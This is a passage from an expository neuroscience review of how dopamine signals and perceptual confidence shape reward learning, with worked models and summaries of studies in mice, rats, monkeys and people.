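Touch gives similar results. De Lafuente and Romo published recordings in 2011 from monkeys that had to report whether they had felt a faint vibration. Dopamine neurons fired more for stronger vibrations. Sarno, de Lafuente and colleagues (2014), in *The dopamine signal in decision-making tasks with stimulus and timing uncertainty*, note that the activity followed a different time course on each of four kinds of trial: vibrations the monkey reported, vibrations it missed, false alarms, and correct reports that there was no vibration. No vibration occurred on the last two kinds, so the difference between them must come from something inside the monkey. The neurons' response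 to the cue that allowed the monkey to answer also correlated with the monkey's uncertainty.

A little evidence comes from people. McGovern, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Human substantia nigra neurons encode decision outcome*, recorded from single neurons in patients sorting sounds into categories and found that uncertainty about the category affected the neurons' activity. The patients had Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, so it's hard to know how well the result applies to healthy brains.

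### Predicted value in mouse frontal cortex and midbrain

*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (Lak, Okun and colleagues, 2020) reports the most complete test so far, which was done in mice. The researchers showed a mouse a striped patch on the left or right of a set of screens, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to indicate the side. It got water for a correct answer and a two-second burst of noise for a wrong one. The contrast of the stripes varied at random from trial to trial, which changed the mouse's confidence. To change the value of the choices, the researchers gave 2.4 microliters of water for correct answers on one side and 1.2 on the other, and swapped the sides without warning every 50 to 350 trials.

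The best policy is to choose the side with the stripes when they are clear, since choosing the other side earns nothing, and to favor the more rewarding side when they are faint. The mice did this, but they were also more likely to repeat a rewarded choice if it had been hard, which does not help when the stimuli come in random order.

In the model that Lak and colleagues fitted, a noisy reading of the stimulus on each trial gives the probabilities p_L and p_R that the stripes were on the left or the right. Multiplying each probability by the learned value of that side gives Q_L and Q_R, and the model picks the side with the larger product. That product is the predicted value Q of the choice, and δ is the reward minus Q. The model has three free parameters: the sensory noise, how much the extra water is worth, and a learning rate that sets how strongly δ changes the learned value. Dropping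 any of the three made the fit worse in eight of ten mice.

Lak and colleagues also modeled a mouse that had realized there were only two reward sizes, which occasionally swapped sides. This mouse would only need to work out which arrangement was in force, and the difficulty of the last trial wouldn't help it do that. The model couldn't reproduce the effect of past difficulty, so the real mice were apparently using the cruder method. The researchers allow that longer training might have changed this.

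The researchers had a value of Q and δ for every trial, so they could look for neural activity that tracked each one. They recorded 1,566 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) of six mice. Of these, 316 responded to events in the task, most around the time the mouse began to turn the wheel. About 95 percent of the 316 responded equally to left and right turns. On correct trials, their average activity around the movement was higher when the stripes had higher contrast and when the pending reward was larger. On errors, their activity was lower and did not vary significantly with contrast.

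Across the population of mPFC neurons, Q predicted activity better than movement did. Lak and colleagues tested both because animals move faster when they expect more, so a neuron's activity might have reflected only how vigorously the mouse moved. They measured how well each neuron's activity followed Q and how well it followed measures of movement such as the acceleration of the wheel. Activity significantly followed Q in 54 neurons and movement in 22.

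The researchers measured dopamine activity in five mice with a protein that glows when neurons are active, collecting the light through a fiber above the VTA. Because this signal is slow, they made the mice wait for a tone before answering, which separated the stimulus from the outcome. Dopamine activity rose with Q, the predicted value of the choice, after the stimulus appeared, and followed δ, the prediction error, after the outcome. A reward produced a stronger response if the stripes had been faint. The stripes were no longer on the screen by then, so some trace of how hard the choice had been must have lasted until the reward came.

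Q accounts for 88 percent of the variation in average mPFC responses and 83 percent of the variation in average dopamine responses to the stimulus, and δ accounts for 97 percent of the variation in average dopamine responses to the outcome. Averaging over many trials removes most of the noise, so Q and δ would predict single responses less accurately. The optical method also sums light from many neurons, so it can't show whether individual dopamine neurons combine confidence with value or whether the combination appears only in the summed signal.

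### Silencing one signal and stimulating the other

Both mPFC and dopamine activity tracked Q before the outcome, so either could have supplied the prediction that the brain subtracts from the reward. Lak and colleagues tested this by interfering with each at particular moments.

The researchers silenced mPFC by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons for 450 milliseconds, starting when the stimulus appeared. In the model, the mouse computes the predicted value of its choice, Q, only after choosing, so lowering Q should leave the current choice unchanged and make the reward more surprising. If silencing lowered the predictions in the worked example by 0.2, the error after a reward would grow from 0.24 to 0.44 on the easy trial and from 0.52 to 0.72 on the hard one. The reward should then have a stronger effect on later choices.

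The results agreed with both predictions. In five mice, silencing mPFC on a random 40 percent of trials had no detectable effect on choices in those trials. When the researchers silenced it throughout whole blocks in six mice, the mice favored the richer side more strongly than in ordinary blocks and adjusted faster when the sides swapped. Their reaction times, movements and sensitivity to contrast did not change significantly. Silencing mPFC at the time of the outcome had no measurable effect.

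Silencing part of the frontal cortex makes an animal learn more from a reward. Poorer vision doesn't explain the mice's lean toward the richer side, because their choices depended no less steeply on contrast. A mouse that sees badly relies more on value, but contrast also affects its choices less steeply.

Dopamine neurons showed the opposite pattern in time. Stimulating them when the stimulus appeared changed neither the current choices nor the influence of reward size on behavior, and stimulating them in the 0.4 seconds before the stimulus also made no difference. Manipulating them at the outcome, however, had a strong effect. In this test the water was equal on both sides, and the researchers paired the reward on one side with light that either excited or suppressed the dopamine neurons. Exciting them shifted later choices toward that side, and suppressing them shifted choices away from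 it. The shift took about eight trials to develop, somewhat faster than the roughly twelve trials the mice needed after a real change in reward size. It affected mainly hard trials, and the mice still followed the stripes when they were clear.

Lak and colleagues conclude that the brain treats mPFC activity as predicted value and dopamine activity as prediction error, even though the two look alike before the outcome. The timing complication explains how this could be. The dopamine response to the stimulus would be the error caused by a change in expectation. The mouse could learn nothing useful from that error in this task, because its actions did not affect whether the stimulus was easy or hard. The researchers suggest that stimulating dopamine at this point might matter in a task where an earlier choice determines which stimulus the animal sees. They also propose that mPFC sends the predicted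 value to the midbrain, where inhibitory neurons may help to subtract it from the reward.

This explanation is plausible, and the manipulations support it better than any recording could. But in the two tests before the outcome, the researchers silenced mPFC and stimulated dopamine neurons. If the brain had been using early dopamine as its prediction, extra dopamine should have raised Q and weakened learning, so the lack of an effect counts against that idea. It is weaker evidence that the natural dopamine response has no role at all, because the stimulation added to that response instead of removing it.

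The proposed route from mPFC to the midbrain also remains an inference, because none of the experiments measured dopamine while mPFC was silenced. Lak and colleagues injected the virus that made the inhibitory neurons sensitive to light into only one side of the brain. This might help explain why silencing didn't affect current choices, although silencing one side was enough to change learning. They also note that some of the inhibitory neurons they activated may send fibers to the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, and that the rhythm of the light pulses could have caused unnatural oscillations. They think both are unlikely to explain the results.

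The recordings show that mPFC activity varies with confidence, and the silencing shows that the activity matters for learning. For the study of confidence, the most important gap is that neither result shows that the variation matters for learning. The model reproduces the effect of silencing mPFC by subtracting the same constant from Q on every trial, so silencing a region that carried only the learned value V, and no information about confidence, could have the same effect. A direct test would be to silence mPFC and see whether rewards after hard and easy choices still have different effects.

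### Whether dopamine affects the choice itself

There is some evidence that dopamine affects decisions before the outcome. Liebana and colleagues cite an experiment in which manipulating the dopamine fibers that run to the posterior (rear) striatum influenced animals' judgments of sounds. They consider this result alongside the mouse study of vision and conclude that dopamine responses to stimuli have no large or consistent effect on the decision in progress.

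The two results may not conflict. They involve different senses and different sets of fibers, and light delivered above the VTA may not reach the neurons that supply the posterior striatum. Studies also disagree much more about what dopamine signals in the posterior striatum than in other parts of the striatum. They have interpreted it as a signal of stimulus expectation, of novelty, or of errors in predicting the animal's own actions.

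Schmack and colleagues (2021) found evidence in mice that dopamine can affect perception. The mice listened for a tone hidden in noise and then waited for a reward, and the researchers used the length of the wait to measure confidence. Sometimes a mouse reported a tone that wasn't there and then waited a long time. The researchers treated these confident false alarms as the mouse equivalent of hallucinations, partly because people who made more of them in a similar task also reported more hallucinations in daily life. Dopamine in the striatum was higher than usual before trials with these false alarms. Stimulating dopamine neurons that project to the striatum made the false alarms more common, and haloperidol, a drug for psychosis that blocks dopamine receptors, reversed the increase.

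This is a causal effect of dopamine before the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the view that dopamine only drives learning. But it doesn't show that early dopamine carries the animal's confidence. Extra dopamine might make a mouse more likely to mistake noise for a tone. Confidence computed from that distorted evidence would be high, so the mouse would wait. Dopamine would then be changing the input to the confidence estimate, and the estimate itself could be computed elsewhere.

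*Dopamine Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Reflect Confidence in Detecting the Occurrence*, a study by Wilod Versprille, McKenzie and colleagues published in April 2026, found that rats went through with wrong choices even after their dopamine began to fall. On half the trials, a light came on for as little as 30 milliseconds, and on the other half it stayed off. Each of the twelve rats then went to one food tray to report a light or to another to report none. In the second before the choice, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens stayed high if the choice was correct and began to fall if it was wrong. If animals use early dopamine to judge their own choices, one might expect the rats to have changed their minds when it fell. The researchers suggest that less than a second may have been too little time to reconsider.

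That early fall should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers smoothed their recordings with a one-second moving average centered on each moment, so every point includes data from the following half second. The outcome came immediately after the choice, so a drop caused by the outcome would also have lowered the smoothed signal just before it. Smoothing can't account for changes more than half a second before the outcome, but it could exaggerate the difference between correct trials and errors.

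They also looked for a direct link with confidence by comparing the fastest quarter of choices with the slowest, assuming that quick choices are confident ones. Dopamine was higher before fast correct choices, but the effect of speed was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.09), and speed is an indirect measure of confidence. The effect of making the task harder is more convincing. When the rats had to detect flashes of only 10 milliseconds, dopamine no longer differed before correct and wrong choices, and the response to a reward grew.

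### What else dopamine might carry

Perceived intensity, rather than confidence, could explain most of the dopamine response before the outcome. Dopamine neurons respond to intense stimuli of many kinds, often in a quick first phase that precedes any response to value. Faint stripes are less intense than clear ones, and when the animal makes an error, it may have registered the stripes more weakly than usual.

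Stimulus intensity explains the other results less well. The size of a pending reward changes the dopamine response to identical stripes. When the reward arrives, the effect of contrast reverses, and the weakest stimuli are followed by the largest dopamine responses. Intensity also does not easily explain the 2026 results in rats, whose dopamine behaved the same way when they correctly reported no light as when they correctly reported one, because an absent light has no intensity. Wilod Versprille and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and their finding contrasts with a 2021 report by Kutlu and colleagues that accumbens dopamine in mice follows the perceived salience of a stimulus.

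Some dopamine neurons carry a signal related to movement in addition to the prediction error δ. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* examines mouse dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum and respond more when the animal chooses the side opposite the recording site. The study found that the effect of the chosen side is distinct from the effect of the error, so a prediction error tied to a specific action does not explain this preference.

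How much this matters depends on the size of the extra component. In *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* (2020), Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues recorded from dopamine fibers in the lower, inner and outer parts of the striatum while mice sorted odor mixtures for water. They expected the signals to differ between regions. A single temporal-difference error, computed moment by moment, reproduced nearly all of the activity in all three, although the activity had at first seemed related to value at one point in the trial, confidence at another and reward at a third.

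One comparison isolates the effect of expectation particularly well. One port gave a large or a medium drop of water at random, and the other gave a medium or a small one. The medium drop was therefore worse than expected at the first port and better than expected at the second, and it produced a smaller dopamine response at the first. In the outer part of the striatum, responses to reward were more positive overall than in the other regions and didn't dip when a reward was worse than expected. The inner part also showed the preference for movements toward the opposite side.

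Dopamine neurons can also respond to a cue that has never been paired with reward. In an experiment called sensory preconditioning, an animal first learns, with no reward involved, that a light follows a tone. It then learns that the light predicts food. When it later hears the tone, its dopamine neurons respond. A learner that only stored the value of each cue from experience would not respond to the tone. Some researchers conclude that dopamine carries errors about any unexpected event, including a change in a reward's flavor that leaves its value the same.

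Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, tries to keep reward at the center. In that account, an animal's predictions depend on its probabilistic beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. An animal that believes a tone leads to a light, and the light to food, has good reason to expect food when it hears the tone. This explains inferred value well, but errors about value-neutral changes are harder to explain. Whether dopamine neurons respond only to errors about reward or to errors in many kinds of prediction, including reward, a prediction of reward would still have to include the chance of having chosen correctly.

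A more radical proposal is that dopamine signals something like confidence directly. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, work within active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as forms of probabilistic inference. They propose that dopamine encodes the precision of an animal's beliefs about what to do, which is roughly its confidence that its chosen course of action will lead to the outcome it wants. They tested this by scanning the brains of people deciding how long to hold out for a high offer before settling for a low one, at the risk of ending up with nothing.

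Before an outcome, this proposal and the prediction-error account are hard to tell apart, because dopamine rises with confidence in both. The response to the outcome should help distinguish them. The dopamine response to a reward is smallest after a confident choice, when the animal is most certain that it succeeded. If dopamine followed the *level* of certainty, the response should be largest then. Supporters could answer that dopamine follows *changes* in certainty, which are greatest when a doubtful choice is rewarded. That would fit the data, but it would also make precision behave almost exactly like a prediction error. Brain imaging can't show which account is right, because it measures blood flow to the midbrain, which other kinds of neurons also affect.

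The most direct recent challenge to the prediction-error account came from a theory called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In this theory, when a reward arrives, an animal learns how often a given cue came before rewards, whereas a prediction-error learner learns how often a reward follows the cue. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) compared the two theories in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught 30 mice that one odor led to water 75 percent of the time. They then gave some of the mice additional water on trials without any odor, and gave others the same additional water after a new odor.

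Half of all rewards now followed the original odor in both groups, so a backward-looking learner should treat the groups alike. A standard measure of contingency, the chance of water with the odor minus the chance without it, also fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both. But the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the original odor, and their dopamine response to it shrank over several days. In the mice that got announced water, licking persisted and the dopamine response fell much less.

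Temporal-difference learning can explain this because the prediction error at the odor equals what the mouse expects after smelling it minus what it expected just before. Water that may come at any moment raises the expectation between trials, so the odor adds less. If a separate odor always announces the additional water, a mouse that smells nothing has little reason to expect any, so the original odor still adds much to its expectation. The explanation works only if the model also makes a prediction for the time between trials. Earlier studies rejected it because they used simpler models that predicted nothing during that time, and those models failed.

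The experiment shows that the prediction error depends on what the animal takes its situation to be, but it doesn't test perceptual confidence, because those odors were easy to identify. Theorists call what the animal takes its situation to be a belief state, a set of probabilities for the situations it might be in. The probabilities p_L and p_R in the striped-patch task are a simple belief state with two possibilities. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018), Babayan, Uchida and Gershman studied how belief states affect dopamine when mice can't be sure which situation they face. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the work of Qian and colleagues, also interprets their data in terms of belief states and treats the prediction-error account as reaffirmed.

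That judgment seems fair for the main dopamine pathways but too strong for dopamine as a whole, because some dopamine neurons respond to movement and the role of the posterior striatum is unsettled. Confidence-dependent prediction errors are the best available explanation of activity in the VTA and the nucleus accumbens at the time of an outcome. No rival explains why a reward produces a larger response when the stimulus before it was hard to see, even though that stimulus is already gone.

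Uncertainty could also affect learning without changing δ, by changing how much an animal learns from an error of a given size. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople) found that rats adjust their learning rate this way when they are unsure whether conditions have changed. The adjustment strongly affected their behavior, but dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens didn't reflect it. So dopamine there appears to carry only the error, and some other part of the brain must determine how much weight the error gets.

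## How confidence changes what is learned from an outcome

If animals learn from prediction errors, a reward for a hard choice should affect later behavior more than the same reward for an easy one. Lak, Hueske and colleagues looked for this effect in six data sets from rats, mice and people (*Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, 2020). The subjects were well trained, and only the current stimulus determined which answer was correct.

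In one set, 16 rats smelled a mixture of two odors and went left or right. After a reward for a hard choice, they tended to go to the same side again, but they showed almost no such tendency after a reward for an easy choice. The bias appeared only when the new mixture was also hard, because a clear odor determined the choice regardless of what had happened before. The other sets showed the same pattern.

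| Subjects | Judgment | Number | p-value for the effect of past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Which odor is stronger | 16 | 0.003 |
| Rats | Which side has more clicks | 5 | 0.007 |
| Mice | Which of two tones is stronger | 6 | 0.01 |
| Mice | Which side has the stripes | 12 | 0.001 |
| People | Which dots move more coherently | 23 | below 0.05 |
| Rats | Odors and sounds in random order | 6 | 0.008 (sound, then odor); 0.01 (odor, then sound) |

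Most individuals showed the bias, but some showed almost none and a few showed the reverse. The p-values don't indicate how large it was. The bias tended to be stronger in individuals that made fewer careless errors on easy trials, so inattention is an unlikely cause. Many still showed signs of it after three or four months of almost daily training.

### From one reward to the next choice

Suppose an animal values left and right equally, at 0.8, and a correct left choice earns it a reward of 1. In the earlier worked example, the prediction error δ was 0.24 if the choice was easy and 0.52 if it was hard. The animal adds a fraction of this error, set by a learning rate α, to the value of the action it took:

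V ← V + αδ

With α at 0.2, the value of going left rises to 0.848 after the easy choice and to 0.904 after the hard one. The value of going right is still 0.8.

On the next trial, the animal picks the side with the larger predicted value, pV. If V were equal for both sides, it would go left whenever left seemed more than 50 percent likely to be correct. This threshold drops to 48.5 percent after the easy reward and to 46.9 percent after the hard one. If the next mixture is exactly even, noise makes the animal's estimate of this probability equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so it goes left 51.5 percent of the time after the easy reward and 53.1 percent after the hard one.

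This bias has little effect when the stimulus is clear. With the rats' sensory noise of 18 percentage points, the reward for a hard choice would raise correct choices on an 80 percent mixture only from 95.2 to 95.9 percent. A second reward for a hard left choice would raise the value of left to 0.996, and the animal would then choose left on 55.4 percent of even mixtures. The rats' observed bias was also slightly stronger after two such rewards in a row.

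A learner that ignored confidence would compare the reward with the average payoff for going left. After either choice, its error would be 0.2 and the value of left would rise to 0.84. When Lak and colleagues simulated this kind of learner, its real bias did not depend on past difficulty. The real bias of a simulated animal that habitually repeated rewarded choices didn't depend on it either. A learner that stored a separate value for every mixture would get larger errors after hard mixtures, but what it learned about one mixture wouldn't affect its choice on another.

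The formula also predicts that an animal will turn away from a choice that fails, especially if it was confident in that choice. The data on this prediction were much less consistent. Some individuals changed their choices after errors and others didn't, and well-trained animals make too few errors for a close analysis. Similarly, the example mouse in *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions* favored the right side after choosing it correctly, but choosing it incorrectly had little effect on its preference.

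### Slow drifts and tired senses

A drifting preference could produce the same pattern without any learning. Suppose a rat favors the left for a few minutes. During that time it will get more of the hard left trials correct and also go left more often on the trials that follow. It gets easy left trials correct whether or not it favors the left, so those correct trials don't cluster in the same way. Left choices would then be more common after rewarded hard left choices even if the rat had learned nothing from the rewards.

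Lak and colleagues separated the effect of a reward from slow drift in the animal's bias by comparing the trials before and after each reward. A reward can't affect an earlier choice, but slow drift affects both trials about equally, so subtracting the earlier bias from the later one removes most of the drift. After this subtraction, the difficulty of the rewarded trial still affected the bias in the next choice.

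Sensory adaptation is another possible cause. A strong odor might leave the nose less sensitive to that odor, which would push the next choice the other way. This push would be greatest after easy trials, so rats would repeat their choices less often after those. Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues (2020), in *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, found a similar bias in people, whose choices shifted away from the direction of the previous evidence.

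Six rats that judged odors and sounds in random order provide the best test of whether sensory adaptation explains why one decision biases the next. A rewarded hard decision about a sound biased their next decision about an odor, and vice versa. Adaptation in the nose can't affect hearing, so it can't explain the bias between senses. But the bias was weaker between senses than within one, so a process specific to the stimulus probably also contributes.

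The transfer between senses also helps to identify what the animal updates. Lak and colleagues' second model, a classifier, moves the boundary between the two odors, and moves it further when its confidence was low. It reproduced the bias within one sense just as well, but moving a boundary between odors shouldn't affect choices about sounds, whereas a change in the value of going left would affect both. *Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects* (Thothathri, Talluri and colleagues, 2026) reports that past choices influenced eight monkeys less when a judgment was not tied to a fixed movement. This fits the idea that animals learn the value of actions, although it concerns past choices in general and doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

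### When the bias is useful

When trials are independent, any bias toward the last rewarded side is a mistake, but it can lose the animal very few rewards. The animal in the example picks the less likely side only when the two seem almost equally likely. If the mixtures were spread evenly from 20 to 80 percent, its bias after a rewarded hard choice would lose it less than one reward per thousand trials. The loss grows roughly with the square of the bias, so an animal that learned faster would lose more. Still, a small loss could explain why months of training don't eliminate the bias.

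The bias becomes useful if events are correlated in time. If the correct side repeated on 53 percent of trials, the best policy after a rewarded left choice would be to choose left again whenever left seemed more than 47 percent likely. The animal does almost exactly this after being rewarded for a hard choice. According to Liebana and colleagues, people and animals learn to repeat their choices where stimuli tend to repeat and to alternate where stimuli alternate, and dopamine in one part of the striatum appears to track these patterns.

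Correlation between trials doesn't explain why difficulty should matter, though. A reward shows that left was correct whether the trial was hard or easy, so a tendency for sides to repeat would justify the same bias after both. Lak and colleagues give another reason that does depend on difficulty: the boundary between the categories might move. Success with a 52 percent mixture helps the animal locate the boundary, whereas it would probably succeed with a 95 percent mixture wherever the boundary was.

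This second reason doesn't justify the transfer between senses, because a sound that is hard to classify provides no information about the boundary between two odors. The animals may be using a simple, general rule that helps in many natural situations and does little harm in the rest.

### How much confidence should matter

*Learning optimal decisions with confidence* (Drugowitsch, Mendonça and colleagues, 2019) examines the ideal amount of learning mathematically, for a decision maker that receives many noisy inputs, as a brain area does from thousands of neurons. The decision maker gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs over time, and chooses when the total reaches a limit. It doesn't know the best weights, so it has to learn them from whether its choices turn out to be correct.

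Bayes' rule determines how its beliefs about the weights should change after each outcome. The exact calculation is impractical, but Drugowitsch and colleagues derived a close approximation in which confidence controls the size of the change through a multiplier:

ξ = φ(γ) / Φ(γ)

Here Φ(γ) is the probability that the decision maker had assigned to the correct answer. It equals the decision maker's confidence if the choice was correct, and one minus that confidence if the choice was wrong. Φ(γ) is also the area under a standard bell curve to the left of γ, and φ(γ) is the curve's height at γ.

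The next table compares this multiplier with the size of the prediction error in the simple rule, for an animal that has learned the full value of the reward (V = 1).

| Outcome | Confidence | Size of prediction error | Bayesian multiplier ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The two columns have different units, but in both, a confident success should produce the least learning and a confident error the most. The Bayesian multiplier is about twice as large for confident errors as for doubtful ones, while the prediction error is only 1.6 times as large. The full Bayesian rule also has terms that change uncertain weights more than well-established ones and reduce learning somewhat after slow choices.

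In simulations of 1,000 decisions, the approximation did about as well as exact Bayesian learning. A standard rule that ignored confidence and changed the weights only after errors did worse, and it failed with 50 inputs. A brain might not need the full calculation. *The impact of learning on perceptual decisions* describes a shortcut that uses decision time in place of confidence, since slow decisions tend to be hard ones.

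Confidence changes the predicted reward in the simple rule and how far the weights move in the Bayesian rule. Both rules predict the bias that follows a reward for a hard choice, so that bias can't distinguish them. Cortese (2021), in *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning*, lists several points where confidence could enter learning, including the learning rate, and argues that telling them apart will take specially designed experiments and comparisons between fitted models.

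A Bayesian learner in a stable world would gradually become sure of its weights and stop changing them. If it assumes that the world changes slowly, it keeps adjusting its weights and repeating rewarded choices, especially hard ones, as the trained animals did.

The best rule also depends on how reliable the feedback is. If one outcome in ten is reported incorrectly, the same mathematics shows that the multiplier after an apparent error falls from 2.06 to 0.59 for a choice made with 0.95 confidence. At 0.999 confidence it falls from 3.37 to 0.03, so a learner whose confidence is justified should almost ignore the feedback.

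Both rules describe a learner that already knows which cues matter. That was true of the trained mice whose dopamine neurons Lak and colleagues manipulated, but mice still learning a task are more complicated. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice, starting with their first day on the task, to report which side a striped patch was on, and 30 of them learned. Some learned to respond to stripes on only one side and made the opposite choice whenever those stripes were absent. They became equally accurate on both sides, so they should have expected rewards equally on both. However, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum still responded strongly to rewards on the side whose stripes they hadn't learned to use. Their reward predictions seem to have included only the cues that each mouse had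 linked to a choice.

### Confidence in place of a reward

After a reward, animals are more likely to repeat a choice they were unsure of than one they were confident in. Bosch and colleagues found the opposite in people, who were more likely to repeat a choice when they had rated their confidence in it as high. *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* similarly explains people's adaptation to repeating or alternating stimuli as the result of giving more weight to past choices made with confidence.

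This makes sense when there is no feedback, because a more confident choice is better evidence of which side was correct. Suppose again that the correct side repeats on 53 percent of trials. After a left choice made with 0.95 confidence, the chance that left is correct next time is 52.7 percent. After one made with 0.6 confidence, it is only 50.6 percent. When there is feedback, the outcome is more informative if confidence was low.

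People can also improve at a task without feedback. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (2016), Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues asked 29 women to judge which way a faint striped patch was tilted. The patch appeared in visual noise for a tenth of a second, and the women never found out whether they were right. Over one training session, the contrast they needed to get about 80 percent correct fell from 8.6 to 7.7 percent. Separate tests showed that they had improved for the range of angles they had practiced but not for another range, and the difference was still detectable ten weeks later.

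Guggenmos and colleagues explain this with a confidence prediction error, which is the person's current confidence c minus a running average of past confidence, c̄:

δ_c = c − c̄

In their model, a positive error strengthens whichever connections between visual detectors and the decision were just active, and a negative error weakens them. When they fitted the model to the women's choices and ratings, the connections carrying useful information grew stronger over the session and those carrying noise grew weaker.

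Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, rose and fell with this error, even after the researchers accounted for the strength of the stimulus. Women with a stronger response in the left ventral striatum improved more (a correlation of 0.40). On the right side, the correlation was 0.27 and not statistically significant. The link between the striatal response and improvement is suggestive, but with 29 people the estimate is imprecise, and a correlation can't show that the response caused the improvement.

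*The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022) tested whether confidence can also change how much people value things. In each of 11 blocks, 64 people learned about five new symbols by choosing between two at a time and seeing how many one-euro coins their choice had earned. In nine blocks, participants then stopped seeing the outcomes for 5 to 15 trials, but knew they would still receive the money.

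During these trials their accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence rose (p = 0.002). They also tended to become more consistent when the same pair came up again, although this effect fell just short of significance. Ptasczynski and colleagues explain the changes with a rule in which confidence takes the place of the missing reward:

v ← v + γ_c(c − c̄)

Here v is the value of the chosen symbol and γ_c determines how strongly confidence affects it. This rule fitted the choices better than models in which values stayed fixed, fell without feedback, or rose after every choice regardless of confidence. People who learned faster from rewards also had a larger γ_c, which may mean that learning from rewards and learning from confidence share a mechanism.

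The evidence is weaker than the model comparison might suggest. If confidence raises the value of favored symbols, the gap between people's ratings of good and bad symbols should widen, but overall it did not widen significantly. The best model also predicts a slight rise in accuracy that did not occur. Ptasczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are subtle and could be false positives.

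In ordinary life, people get feedback on only some of their decisions. In *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (2024), Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides gave 23 people feedback on half of their judgments about moving dots. After each judgment, participants could double the stakes by betting that they were right. When the same direction came up again after a trial without feedback, they were more likely to repeat their answer if they had bet on it.

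That alone doesn't show learning, because people bet more often when they are right, and a correct answer is worth repeating when the same stimulus returns. Balsdon and colleagues simulated people who learned only from feedback, and the simulations rarely produced a difference that large (p = 0.046). In their best model, confidence replaced feedback on trials without it and formed part of the predicted reward on the other trials. In brain scans, confidence was associated with upper parts of the striatum and explicit feedback with lower parts. The two signals seemed to combine in a neighboring structure, the external globus pallidus.

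### Confident mistakes

Learning from confidence works only as well as confidence tracks the truth. In the experiment with tilted patches, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, so strengthening whatever had produced a confident judgment usually helped. If a person starts out with a mistaken belief, the same process can strengthen it.

Suppose someone has had bad luck with a good symbol and wrongly values a worse one €2 higher. In the model of Ptasczynski and colleagues, with typical noise in the choices, this gap gives a confidence of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the person's average confidence is 0.2 and γ_c is 5, choosing the worse symbol raises its value by about 32 cents, which makes the next choice more confident. After three such choices the gap is about €3.66 and confidence has risen to 0.46, although the person has learned nothing new about either symbol.

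If each symbol had its own average, the process would slow down as that average caught up with the person's confidence. The version that fitted best uses a single average for all symbols, so a favorite can keep gaining value for much longer. Ptasczynski and colleagues suggest that exaggerating preferences might protect them from fading in memory. That would help when the preferences are right, but it would preserve wrong ones just as well. A language model trained on its own confidence could have the same problem.

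*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, a 2025 experiment, asked people to pick the human-written text from pairs in which AI had written the other. People who got feedback and people who didn't were about equally confident on average, but their accuracy differed most when they were most confident. At that level, people without feedback made the most errors and did worse than chance. This shows that people can be least accurate when they feel most certain, and learning from confidence would then make them worse. The experiment doesn't show that confidence strengthened wrong ideas about how AI writes, because people may have started with those ideas.

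Late feedback may not fully correct a mistaken belief. In *Initial Expectations and Confidence Affect the Formation of Novel Self-Beliefs* (2025), people formed beliefs about their own abilities from feedback and became more confident in them over time. When later feedback contradicted those beliefs, they largely ignored it but still learned a little. Under the Bayesian rule, a confident error should instead produce the most learning when the feedback is reliable.

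Low confidence can also be useful without feedback, because it can make people more careful. In *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* (2019), Desender, Boldt and colleagues analyzed three perceptual tasks and found that people required more evidence for their next decision after making a choice with low confidence. That next decision was slower and more accurate, whether or not the low-confidence choice had been correct.

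## How low confidence leads to a search for information

An animal that doubts its choice can sometimes look again before it learns the outcome, and change its mind. A second look takes time or effort, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to correct a wrong choice.

### When another look is worth its cost

Let R be the reward for a correct answer, with nothing for a wrong one. Let p₁ be the animal's confidence now, p₂ the accuracy it can expect after another look, and c the cost of looking. The value of information is the expected gain in reward minus that cost:

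VOI = R(p₂ − p₁) − c

Suppose a correct choice earns a reward of 1, and taking another look subtracts 0.1 from what the animal earns. If another look would raise accuracy from 0.6 to 0.85, its net value is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so the animal should look. The animal should stick with its choice if another look would raise accuracy only from 0.9 to 0.93, because the net value is then 0.03 − 0.1 = −0.07.

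The same second look can produce both results. Suppose its evidence is noisy in the way that signal detection theory assumes, and an animal relying on it alone would be right 84 percent of the time. In 1,000 trials with a confidence of 0.6, combining this evidence with what the animal already had would correct 315 errors and spoil 69 correct choices. With a confidence of 0.9, there would be only 100 errors before the look, which would correct 46 of them and spoil 16 correct choices. If a look must raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, it stops being worthwhile once confidence passes about 0.78.

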